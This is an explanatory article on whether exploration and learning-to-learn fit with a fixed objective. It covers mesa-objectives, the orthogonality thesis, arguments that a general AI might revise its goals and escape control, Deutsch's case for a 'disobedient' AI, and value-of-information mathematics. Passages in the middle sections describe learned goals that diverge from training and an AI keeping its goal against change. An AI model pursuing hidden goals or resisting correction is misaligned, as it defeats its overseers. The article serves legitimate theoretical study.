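# Whether meta-learning and open-ended exploration are compatible with goal-directedness under a fixed objective

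## Fixed objectives, exploration and learning to learn

An objective is a rule that scores outcomes. Engineers use objectives to select among candidate systems, and an agent can use one to choose its actions. An objective is fixed if nothing the system learns or does changes it. Artificial intelligence researchers and philosophers of agency disagree about whether a system under a fixed objective can also explore in an open-ended way and learn new ways of learning.

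Some hold that open-ended exploration is incompatible with a fixed objective. They argue that a mind able to think about anything must follow an inquiry without knowing where it will lead, and that a mind serving one unchanging score is not free to do that. Others reply that a competent agent with any goal explores when it lacks information, and that engineers already use a single unchanging reward to train systems that explore. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because writers use "objective", "reward" and "goal" interchangeably, and because "compatible" has at least four meanings in this debate.

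### Three places for an objective

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to reach the door of each maze it is put in, and trains it by reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each step, called the reward, and the training process adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the total. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

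Suppose that every door in the training mazes happens to be red. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish three objectives. The first is the programmer's intended goal. The second is the base objective, which the training process applies, in this case a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The third is in the trained agent itself. If the agent works by searching among possible plans, it needs a criterion for picking one, and this criterion is called the mesa-objective, from the Greek for "below".

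If an agent is trained where every door is red and nothing else is, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the trained agent may go to the door, or it may competently seek out the red objects. Once training has stopped, the agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective, only on what it learned in training.

A trained network may not have a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, and Hubinger and colleagues think the same is true of most networks that classify images. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, a gap between training signal and learned goal can arise outside reinforcement learning too, in any flexible model that learns by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment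 of a network's parameters), including a model that learns to predict the next word.

A utility function is an objective held by an agent. It assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every number or adding ten to each does not change the agent's preferences. Reward is a number that the training process uses, and whether an agent ends up preferring outcomes with more of it is an empirical question. Evidence that a system trained on a fixed reward explores freely therefore does not by itself show that an agent with a fixed goal would, because the trained system may hold some other goal or none.

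### Telling whether a system has a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised to bring about some outcome across changing circumstances. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), one of several attempts to quantify it, starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a thing when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure compares predictions of the system's behaviour that assume it is pursuing a given utility function with some level of competence to predictions based on pure chance.

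In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. The maximum score, 0.69, goes to a mouse that always gets the cheese but also, a little oddly, to one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as far from random.

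A clumsy mouse that is trying hard would score badly on this measure. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) therefore separate effort from ability. They divide how much better than random an agent does by how much better than random it could have done by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent fully used its abilities, even if it did the task poorly.

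Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such number measures an objective property. How would we distinguish a mouse that wants this piece of cheese from one that wants any cheese, or one that wants to stop being hungry? In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits the system, and different modellers will choose different models. The maze agent shows that the worry is real. As long as all doors are red, the hypotheses that it seeks doors and that it seeks red things predict its behaviour equally well, so watching it cannot tell us which is true.

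A change of circumstances can separate them, which is why the definition above mentions it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests that alter the environment with probes that try to read an agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activations. This can show that some attributions of goals are wrong, but it does not fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because the experimenter still has to decide which goals to test for.

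### Exploration and open-endedness

An agent explores when it acts to gain information or reach new situations, and exploits when it uses what it already knows. In a maze it only partly knows, taking the route that worked last time is exploitation, and trying a passage it has never entered is exploration.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes exploration by reinforcement-learning agents as learning how to increase expected reward in the future. Under that description, exploration already serves an objective, so anyone who thinks real inquiry serves nothing beyond itself will object to it. The broader definition leaves open whether exploration serves an objective.

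An agent can explore for a while and finish. An open-ended process keeps going, and its products stay interesting. Hughes and colleagues, who believe (as their title announces) that superhuman intelligence requires this property, make it precise with the help of an observer. The system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. The observer watches, and tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

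- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ whose expected error ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for any artifact T, having seen more of the earlier ones makes the expected error smaller. The past helps.

The novelty and learnability conditions each exclude cases that the other allows. A television showing random static is learnable, in the sense that an observer soon learns the statistics of static, but it then offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the set to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, every switch brings novelty, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

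Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, because both conditions refer to the observer's errors. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them new and learn a great deal. An alien with vastly more knowledge of flight could follow every design and be surprised by none. The machine is therefore open-ended only for the student. The observer's memory also matters, because learning about derivatives does little to help a reader with the chain rule if the reader has since forgotten what a derivative is.

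Hughes and colleagues argue that this is not too subjective to be useful, because experiments can test the claim once we name the observer, for instance by measuring how well people predict what the system does next. The observer must also choose how to measure error before seeing any of the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's products, invent others, and call the result open-ended.

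The definition allows the system to have an objective. One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players of Go. Its successive strategies kept surprising experts, who could still improve by studying them, while the rule for winning stayed the same. They add that this was a narrow domain, and that self-play of this kind won't by itself produce new science. They also consider it an open problem how to direct an open-ended system towards an objective without compromising its open-endedness. AlphaGo therefore shows that open-endedness and a fixed objective can go together in at least one case, but it doesn't settle whether they can in general.

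### Learning to learn

An agent trained on one maze learns one route. In another maze it must start again, and a standard algorithm can need hundreds of thousands of further steps even for a simple navigation task. Meta-learning is an attempt to teach the agent how to learn mazes.

Meta-learning uses two loops. The outer loop picks a maze from a large collection, lets the agent attempt it several times, adds up the rewards, adjusts the agent's parameters so that the next agent does a little better on mazes in general, and repeats the process with another maze. The inner loop is what the agent does within a single maze. It explores, remembers the dead ends, finds the exit, and goes straight there on the next attempt. If the agent is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, this inner learning can take place entirely in that activity. *Causal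 Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the learning continues even after the network's parameters are frozen and the outer loop has stopped.

The outer loop's objective is always to maximise the expected total reward over mazes drawn from the collection. The exit is in a different spot in each maze, so the agent has to find out where the reward is each time.

Small differences in that rule alter how the agent learns to explore. Beck and colleagues include in the rule a number K, the number of attempts that do not count towards the score. When K is zero, every wasted step counts against the agent from the start. When the first few attempts are free, the agent can take risks and look around during them without lowering its score. The same training method can therefore produce agents that explore differently, without the engineer writing an instruction to explore.

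According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning over long tasks, meta-learning is attractive because the outer loop will find any ability the environments demand without anyone having to design it. That is a little optimistic, since in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent trained by one well-known method found a single goal square and then stopped exploring. Meta-learning also prepares an agent only for tasks like those in the training collection, and may make it worse at others. An agent that can master any maze of a certain type is a flexible learner, but it is not necessarily open-ended, because its behavior may no longer surprise an observer who understands how it handles mazes.

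### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about intelligence and fixed goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Under the thesis, a brilliant agent might have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

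By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) quotes a related definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition includes judging which goals are worth having. Somebody who thinks intelligence does include judging one's own ends will find the thesis much less obvious, so part of the disagreement is about how to define the word.

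In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that a highly intelligent agent pursuing the goal in question is possible. The strong form is that such an agent is no harder to make than its goal requires. He argues for the strong form by asking us to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and we would do scientific research if it helped. He concludes that an agent that simply wants paperclips could reason at least as well as we could for the money.

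The strong form could be false while the weak form is true. Perhaps an agent can want only paperclips as long as it never thinks too hard about itself, and it reasons less well as a result. Or perhaps keeping the goal takes extra work that other goals wouldn't need. Yudkowsky accepts that such difficulties would count against him. But he makes the claim only about the space of designs as a whole, so a particular design that cannot hold a particular goal is not a counterexample.

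Neither form of the thesis implies anything about what engineers will build. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to create in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes readers' habit of treating "possible" as "likely", or even concluding that intelligence and goals have no statistical relation. In a small poll that accompanied the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose the reading about possibility. The samples are tiny and the first question was ambiguous, but the results are a reason to use the term carefully.

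### Four senses of "compatible"

Suppose an agent's only final goal is to get out of mazes. Saying that this goal is compatible with exploring freely and learning to learn could mean four different things, and a person can accept one and reject another.

1. Such an agent is possible. This is the territory of the orthogonality thesis, and the opposing view is that a mind tied to one goal could not be generally intelligent at all.
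2. The goal gives the agent reason to explore. Looking down an unfamiliar passage may reveal a shorter way out, but it takes time, and at some point the agent may have reason to stop looking.
3. Training on a fixed reward produces such an agent. Here it matters both whether the trained system explores and whether it wants exits, as opposed to red things. A wrapper-mind, meaning an agent whose outermost decision process serves one unchanging goal, is only one of the things that training might produce.
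4. The goal lasts. An agent that keeps learning may come to understand mazes, exits and itself in terms it did not start with, and it might then no longer want what it wanted at the beginning.

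## The argument that general intelligence cannot serve a fixed goal

Someone who thinks that no generally intelligent agent could have one fixed goal can argue from two premises.

1. General, abstract intelligence requires open-ended exploration.
2. Open-ended exploration cannot be subordinate to a fixed utility function.
3. Therefore a generally intelligent agent cannot serve a fixed utility function.

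The conclusion follows if "open-ended exploration" means the same thing in both premises, but it may not. Machine-learning researchers argue for premise one, and by exploration they mean finding new data and new tasks to learn from. A physicist and two philosophers make the main arguments for premise two, and they have in mind an inquirer that can question its own aims.

### Exploration and generality

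Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, define only what makes one system more general than another. Given a set of tasks with a pass mark for each, system A is more general than system B if A passes more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. The tasks are those that people do, would do or would benefit from. The paper calls a system that keeps becoming more general in this sense an "increasingly general intelligence", and from then on uses "general intelligence" to mean such a system.

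The definition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a virtual assistant, their running example, passes 100 tasks in January and 150 in June, but has become slightly worse at booking taxis. Neither version is then more general than the other, so we cannot rank them.

Jiang and colleagues claim that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration facilitates it. The "if" half means that an agent that explores without end will become ever more general. This depends heavily on two assumptions they make, that the agent keeps its old solutions and that it keeps finding new challenges indefinitely. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and under this definition an agent that loses even one skill no longer counts as more general than it was before. The supply of tasks must also be endless, since with a list of 1,000 tasks the number passed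 can rise at most 1,000 times.

They add that such a system will eventually overtake any system that isn't increasingly general, but this does not follow from the definition. An agent could keep mastering larger mazes forever without learning to book a taxi, so it would never become more general than a simple program that books taxis. To rule this out, exploration has to reach every kind of task that a rival can do, and exploring forever does not guarantee that.

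They defend the "only if" half by saying that we cannot expect an agent to acquire more abilities by exploring less. This leaves open the possibility that it might acquire just as many. Their example of a shopping assistant is more persuasive. The assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often. Its makers retrain it on the pages it has visited, which makes it better at using Amazon, and eventually it never looks anywhere else, even if other shops are cheaper. It earns high rewards throughout. It is stuck because its data depend on what it already does, and more training on the same data does not change its behavior.

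Something has to bring in information from outside this loop, but it need not be the assistant. Jiang and colleagues also describe "offline collection", in which human experts may work out what information a model is missing and gather it. The experts explore, and the model learns from the results. Premise one requires the stronger claim that the intelligent agent explores for itself. That claim must also be about being generally intelligent, not about becoming more so. A widely educated person who learned nothing new after sixty would still be generally intelligent in the ordinary sense.

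Jiang and colleagues also treat exploration as an objective in its own right, which complicates the step to premise two. In one common method they describe, an agent maximises a weighted sum of its reward for the task and an "intrinsic" reward, which might be higher for places it has seldom visited or events it failed to predict. When exploration extends to inventing new environments, a "teacher" program proposes them and receives the most reward for those the learner cannot yet handle but could quickly master. The teacher's reward for a given environment changes as the learner improves, but the rule for calculating it can stay the same.

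In a related argument, Hughes and colleagues claim that superhuman intelligence, the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, requires open-ended invention. People and societies accumulate knowledge this way, so a system that surpasses us so broadly must be able to do it too. The researchers think that training on a fixed dataset won't produce this ability. If the data are regular enough for a model to learn, an observer can learn the same regularities and will eventually stop being surprised by the model's output.

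Hughes and colleagues qualify this claim by noting that any superhuman system will have trained on some total quantity of data, which someone could in principle have collected beforehand. They think this would be very inefficient, because people seldom keep a full record of how ideas develop, and because surprising an observer means adapting to what the observer has already seen. On this view, exploration is necessary in practice but not logically necessary. Their judgement that existing models were not open-ended applied to the models of 2024, which had learned mainly from fixed datasets.

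Whether a system satisfies premise one depends on how long its exploration must last. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it keeps producing novelty up to some time limit. One of their examples is AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month. Premise one is fairly easy to satisfy if a month is enough, but no individual human satisfies it if the exploration must never end.

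Premise one is plausible if it means only that an agent that lacks information, and has nobody to supply it, must explore to become more capable. But an agent with a fixed goal would also have reason to explore in this sense.

### Deutsch on creativity and disobedience

The physicist David Deutsch argues directly for premise two in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*. He starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Deutsch thinks that updating probabilities in light of evidence can only adjust or choose among explanations that somebody has already thought of, and that a thinker also needs the creativity to come up with new ones.

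According to Deutsch, every improvement in chess engines since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines of play likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game. Deutsch thinks the engine manages to play chess precisely because it cannot have such ideas.

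Deutsch then describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas, with no objective set in advance, because no test can certify that an explanation is true. "Objectives are ideas like any others", he writes, so the thinker creates and improves them as it goes along. Nobody can predict which ideas such a thinker will never have. Deutsch therefore wants researchers to aim for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", and to stop training computer programs to meet a testable objective.

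Much of this argument concerns what a thinker is free to think about, but a utility function scores outcomes and need not restrict thought. A game-playing program considers only positions and moves because its designers gave it nothing else to consider. A program with the same goal of winning but a wider view of the world might study psychology to understand its opponent. Someone can also pursue a fixed goal without a test for true explanations. A researcher who only wants to cure malaria doesn't know which theory will help, and has to guess and criticise like anyone else, but she can tell whether her patients recover.

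The player who prefers an interesting game is a better example for Deutsch, since she seems to drop one aim for another. But perhaps she wanted both an interesting game and a win from the start, and a single utility function can give weight to both. Deutsch could fairly object that if we can choose the function after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour could count against it. Anyone who holds that a fixed utility function is compatible with creativity should therefore specify the function beforehand, as we do when we imagine an agent that only wants paperclips.

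Deutsch also argues from history that people were able to innovate for hundreds of thousands of years but hardly ever did. He infers that their cultures suppressed innovation by training everyone to seek rewards and avoid punishments, and concludes that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes that person worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. The slow pace of prehistoric change is weak evidence for this account of prehistoric minds. Even if the account is right, those people obeyed others out of fear, whereas premise two is about an agent's own utility function. A mathematician obsessed with one problem also focuses her creativity narrowly, and she may be very inventive in working on that problem.

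### Thinking about a goal without adopting it

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a conclusion similar to premise two while criticising a standard argument that AI might cause human extinction. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think the thesis and the claim use "intelligence" in different senses. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. But they argue that a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to escape our control, and that a machine with such intelligence could reflect on its goal and possibly revise it.

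Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. To be dangerous, it would have to think beyond the board and realise, for instance, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They argue that it could then also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, since any line between these two thoughts would be arbitrary. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to withdraw. This comparison helps them less than they suppose, because a general who gives up the battle to win the war changes an instrumental goal but keeps her final one.

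Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to an agent that can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal. But if "better" means "wins more games of Go", the claim is false, since the number of wins is among the things held equal, and intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims.

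If "better" instead means "causes less suffering", the Go player may well agree and still keep playing Go. People often understand goals they don't share. A dealer with no interest in stamps can learn what collectors love about them, predict what they will pay, and judge which of two collections is better by the collectors' standards.

Häggström also explains why an agent might examine its goal and keep it. A paperclip-maximiser deciding whether to protect ecosystems instead of making paperclips would compare the options by the number of paperclips, because that is still its goal when it decides. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the agent changes its goal.

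The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an agent could not simply notice that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been something else, roughly to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This answer defines the goal after the fact, like giving the chess player a utility function after the game, and it makes the permanence of final goals true by definition. Häggström also accepts that moral realism, the view that some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants, leaves part of the question unsettled.

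Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, but premise two requires every general intelligence to be like us in this respect. They consider that there may be nothing to reflect on because no goal is better than any other, and that an agent might see that its goal is wrong but feel no motivation to change it. Either possibility would help explain how a general intelligence could keep a strange goal, and Müller and Cannon reasonably ask for an argument that one or the other is true.

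### Constructing an agent with a given goal

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends the orthogonality thesis by describing how one might get an intelligent agent with any goal. One of its examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward function is an input, so the same design works with any reward function. However, no computer could run AIXI, and Müller and Cannon would count its intelligence as merely instrumental because it has no way to revise its reward function.

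Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal, a human society that badly wanted to build an efficient agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. They must also believe that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts. Like Yudkowsky's example of aliens who pay for paperclips, this makes it hard to deny that open-ended research can serve a strange goal. But the research serves the goal only while the people doing it continue to choose that goal, and they could stop. A defender of premise two can therefore accept the example and still deny that an agent could be unable to choose otherwise.

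### Free search and changing objectives

*The Pursuit of General Intelligence and the Limits of Robust Alignment* (2025), a journal paper, combines both premises. According to *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary of the paper, systems that approach general intelligence can explore, adapt and develop goals by themselves, and divergence from human norms is "a logical consequence" of the properties that make open-ended intelligence possible. But those properties already include the ability to develop goals. If these are new final goals, the argument assumes what premise two is supposed to establish, and if they are instrumental goals, nothing follows about the final one. *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a preprint on the same subject, concludes more cautiously that we cannot rule out a general intelligence that forms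 its own objectives and escapes reliable control, which even a firm believer in the orthogonality thesis could accept.

Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, gives a more detailed argument from free exploration to changing goals, and it begins with some simple mathematics. Let Ω(v) be a measure of how successful a system is in state v. Let V be the set of states it could adopt, and V_R the smaller set that remains after someone outside the system imposes restrictions. Then

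max Ω(v) over V ≥ max Ω(v) over V_R.

In other words, taking options away can never improve the best one. Dolgikh infers that freely evolving systems adapt better than constrained ones.

The inequality is true, but it compares the best states available, not the states a search will find in a limited time. Deutsch's chess engines improved because their designers narrowed the search. More importantly for premise two, the same function Ω appears on both sides. The inequality is a reason not to restrict a search, but it presupposes a fixed objective for judging the results. Dolgikh agrees that a system needs an objective. A customer-service program that could either shorten its answers or make its customers happier, with no objective to choose between them, would switch between the two at random and make no progress.

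At a later step, where change enters the argument, Dolgikh argues that an objective must be broad enough not to rule out useful adaptations. An animal's need to survive, for example, makes it look for food but leaves open what it eats. But an objective as broad as "attain maximum goodness" gives no guidance, so Dolgikh suggests that the system keep reinterpreting its objective to fit its circumstances. However, an animal that switches from berries to fish is still trying to survive, so this kind of reinterpretation changes only instrumental goals. If the system reinterprets Ω itself, so that a different outcome counts as success, the inequality no longer supports the argument, because it gives us no common scale for judging whether the system has become better adapted. Dolgikh leaves further analysis of reinterpretation to later work.

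### What a defender of premise two must show

A defender of premise two has to name something that an agent cannot do because its final goal is fixed. An inability to consider certain ideas would qualify, but none of these arguments shows that wanting only paperclips would prevent an agent from considering any idea. Refusing to give up paperclips is part of having that goal. Counting the refusal as a lack of intelligence would make premise two true by definition, and the arguments for premise one would then no longer support the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system needs new data and new tasks, but give no argument that it needs new final goals.

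A more promising argument might be that one cannot fully understand a value without being moved by it. Müller and Cannon mention the tradition, which includes Kant, that really knowing an act to be right gives a person some motivation to do it. If something similar holds for values in general, an agent could not explore them all and remain indifferent, and one with a truly fixed goal would be unable to explore some ideas. Anyone defending this argument would still have to show that the missing understanding makes the agent less capable, for instance at predicting and influencing people. Con artists pose a difficulty for the argument, since they can know very well how much a promise means to their victims without caring about it themselves.

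## How a fixed goal gives an agent reason to explore, and when it stops

An agent that wants only paperclips has a reason to explore, even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. What it learns may change what it does next, and better choices bring more paperclips. Decision theorists can calculate how much exploring is worth to the agent, and the same calculation shows when it should stop.

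### The value of information

Suppose an agent may pull one of two levers, once. The known lever pays 0.5. The unknown lever pays 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. An agent that wants the highest expected payoff pulls the known lever, because the unknown lever's expected payoff is only 0.4.

Now suppose the agent can look inside the machine for free before choosing. It pulls the unknown lever if it sees that the lever pays 1 (probability 0.4), and the known lever if it sees that the unknown one pays nothing (probability 0.6). Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so looking is worth 0.2 to the agent, even though its goal hasn't changed.

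The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent of this kind. He was not quite the first. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits Frank Ramsey with an earlier version in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson with another in 1931. Write *e* for a possible result of the observation, *a* for an act and *U* for utility. Then

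Σₑ P(e) × max over a of E[U | a, e] ≥ max over a of Σₑ P(e) × E[U | a, e].

The left side describes an agent that picks the best act after seeing the result, and the right side describes one that picks an act before seeing it. The first agent can always ignore the result, so it can't do worse, and it does strictly better if there is any chance that the result will change its choice. If the unknown lever could yield at most 0.4, no result would change the choice, so looking would have no value.

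Good's proof assumes that the agent gives up nothing to make the observation, that making it doesn't affect how well the acts turn out, and that the agent has exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem fails for agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, though this depends on how such agents should plan ahead. The first assumption matters most for exploration, because an agent often has to act in order to learn, and while it tries something new it gives up what it could have gained by doing what it knows.

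### Exploration as part of a plan

Suppose the agent can no longer look inside the machine, but has N pulls instead of one. There is a 0.4 probability that the unknown lever always pays 1; otherwise it always pays 0. Pulling it once now earns the agent a payoff and also reveals what the lever will pay on every later pull.

To plan for both effects at once, we can treat the agent's beliefs as part of the situation it is in. Let s be the state of the world and b the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The value of being in that situation is

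V(s, b) = max over a of [expected reward + γ × expected V(s′, b′)],

where s′ and b′ are the state and the beliefs after the action, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive decision problem. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. An action that earns little now can still be the best one if it leads to better beliefs, because the agent can earn more with those beliefs later.

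In the lever example, s never changes, b is the probability that the unknown lever is good, and we can leave out discounting for now. With one pull left and b = 0.4, the best the agent can do is 0.5. If it knew that the unknown lever was good, its last pull would be worth 1, and if it knew that the lever was bad, 0.5. So with two pulls left it compares:

- the known lever: 0.5 now and 0.5 later, which makes 1.0;
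- the unknown lever: an expected 0.4 now, then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 later, which makes 1.1.

The agent tries the unknown lever even though it expects to earn less on that pull. Over N pulls, the expected total is 0.5N if it never tries the unknown lever, and 0.4 + 0.7(N − 1), or 0.7N − 0.3, if it tries it once and then chooses the better lever.

| Pulls | Never try | Try once, then choose |
|---|---|---|
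| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 |

The 0.3 is the expected loss from having to learn by pulling. An agent that could look inside the lever without using a pull would earn 0.7N on average. An agent that has to test the lever loses 0.5 on the test if the lever is bad, which happens 60% of the time. Knowing whether the lever is good adds an average of 0.2 per pull, so the total gain soon exceeds the 0.3 loss as the number of pulls grows.

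The unknown lever doesn't have to be very promising. If it is good with probability p instead of 0.4, the same algebra shows that testing it is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/(N + 1). That threshold is one in eleven with ten pulls and one in a hundred with 99. An agent with a fixed goal and plenty of time will therefore test many things that will probably fail.

If the machine is worth testing, the agent should test it on the first pull, because waiting leaves fewer pulls to use what it learns. After that pull, it knows everything about the machine and has no reason to explore again. Solving the formula exactly is impractical except in small problems, but a trained network can approximate the solution.

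### When a better option stays untried

Even with unlimited pulls, whether an agent should try the unknown lever depends on how much it values future rewards. With discount factor γ, pulling the known lever forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ). Trying the unknown lever first is worth 0.4 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ), which is larger only if γ is greater than 1/3. At 1/3 the two are equal, and below it the agent does better to stay with the known lever.

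Discounting works here like a limit on the number of pulls, and the earlier formulas hold with N = 1/(1 − γ). An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore behaves as if it had ten pulls, and one with γ = 1/3 as if it had one and a half. The less patient agent may pull the known lever forever, because those pulls give it no information about the other lever. Its estimate that the other lever has a 40% chance of being twice as good never changes, so it never gains a reason to try it.

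Patient agents can also miss a better option if payoffs are noisy. Suppose the unknown lever pays 1 on some pulls and 0 on others. A good lever pays 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the agent, with γ = 0.9, thinks both are equally likely. It starts with the unknown lever, because the expected payoff of 0.5 is the same as the known lever's and it may learn something. If the first two pulls pay nothing, the probability that the lever is good drops to 1/17. Going back to the known lever is then worth 5, while pulling the unknown lever again is worth less than 4.9, even if the next pull would reveal whether it is good. The agent therefore goes back to the known lever, and because it gets no more evidence about the other, it never returns to it. A good lever fails on its first two pulls 4% of the time, so if the unknown lever is good, there is at least a 4% chance that the agent permanently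 abandons it.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose among a limited number of prices. Each price is like the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and sales vary by chance. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible plan will not in general learn everything about demand. Such a seller may settle permanently on a less profitable price.

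The plan that is best on average sometimes leads to a permanent mistake, so such a mistake doesn't show that these agents plan badly. A rule that guaranteed finding every good lever would also keep the agent pulling bad ones, and the agent expects to lose more that way than it would gain.

### AIXI stops exploring

Perhaps these agents stop exploring early only because their problems are simple. An agent that considered many more possibilities might always find something worth checking. AIXI, the ideal agent Armstrong used to defend the orthogonality thesis, is the extreme case because it considers every environment a computer could simulate.

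Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. Each of its hypotheses, written ν, is in effect a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Before AIXI has seen anything, it gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν), typically 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI's overall prediction is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses, ξ = Σ w(ν)ν, and it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines value in the same form as the Bayes-adaptive formula, with the complete history of actions and observations in place of s and b. AIXI therefore solves the lever problem across all its hypotheses at once, always with the same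 objective.

Hutter conjectured that in any computable environment AIXI would eventually do as well, on average, as an agent that knew the environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, and extended the result to any fixed set of starting weights. The key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simplified example with two actions. The safe action always yields a reward of 1/2. The risky action yields 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action never yielding a reward, and spreads the rest over all values of i, with smaller probabilities for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9, and values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

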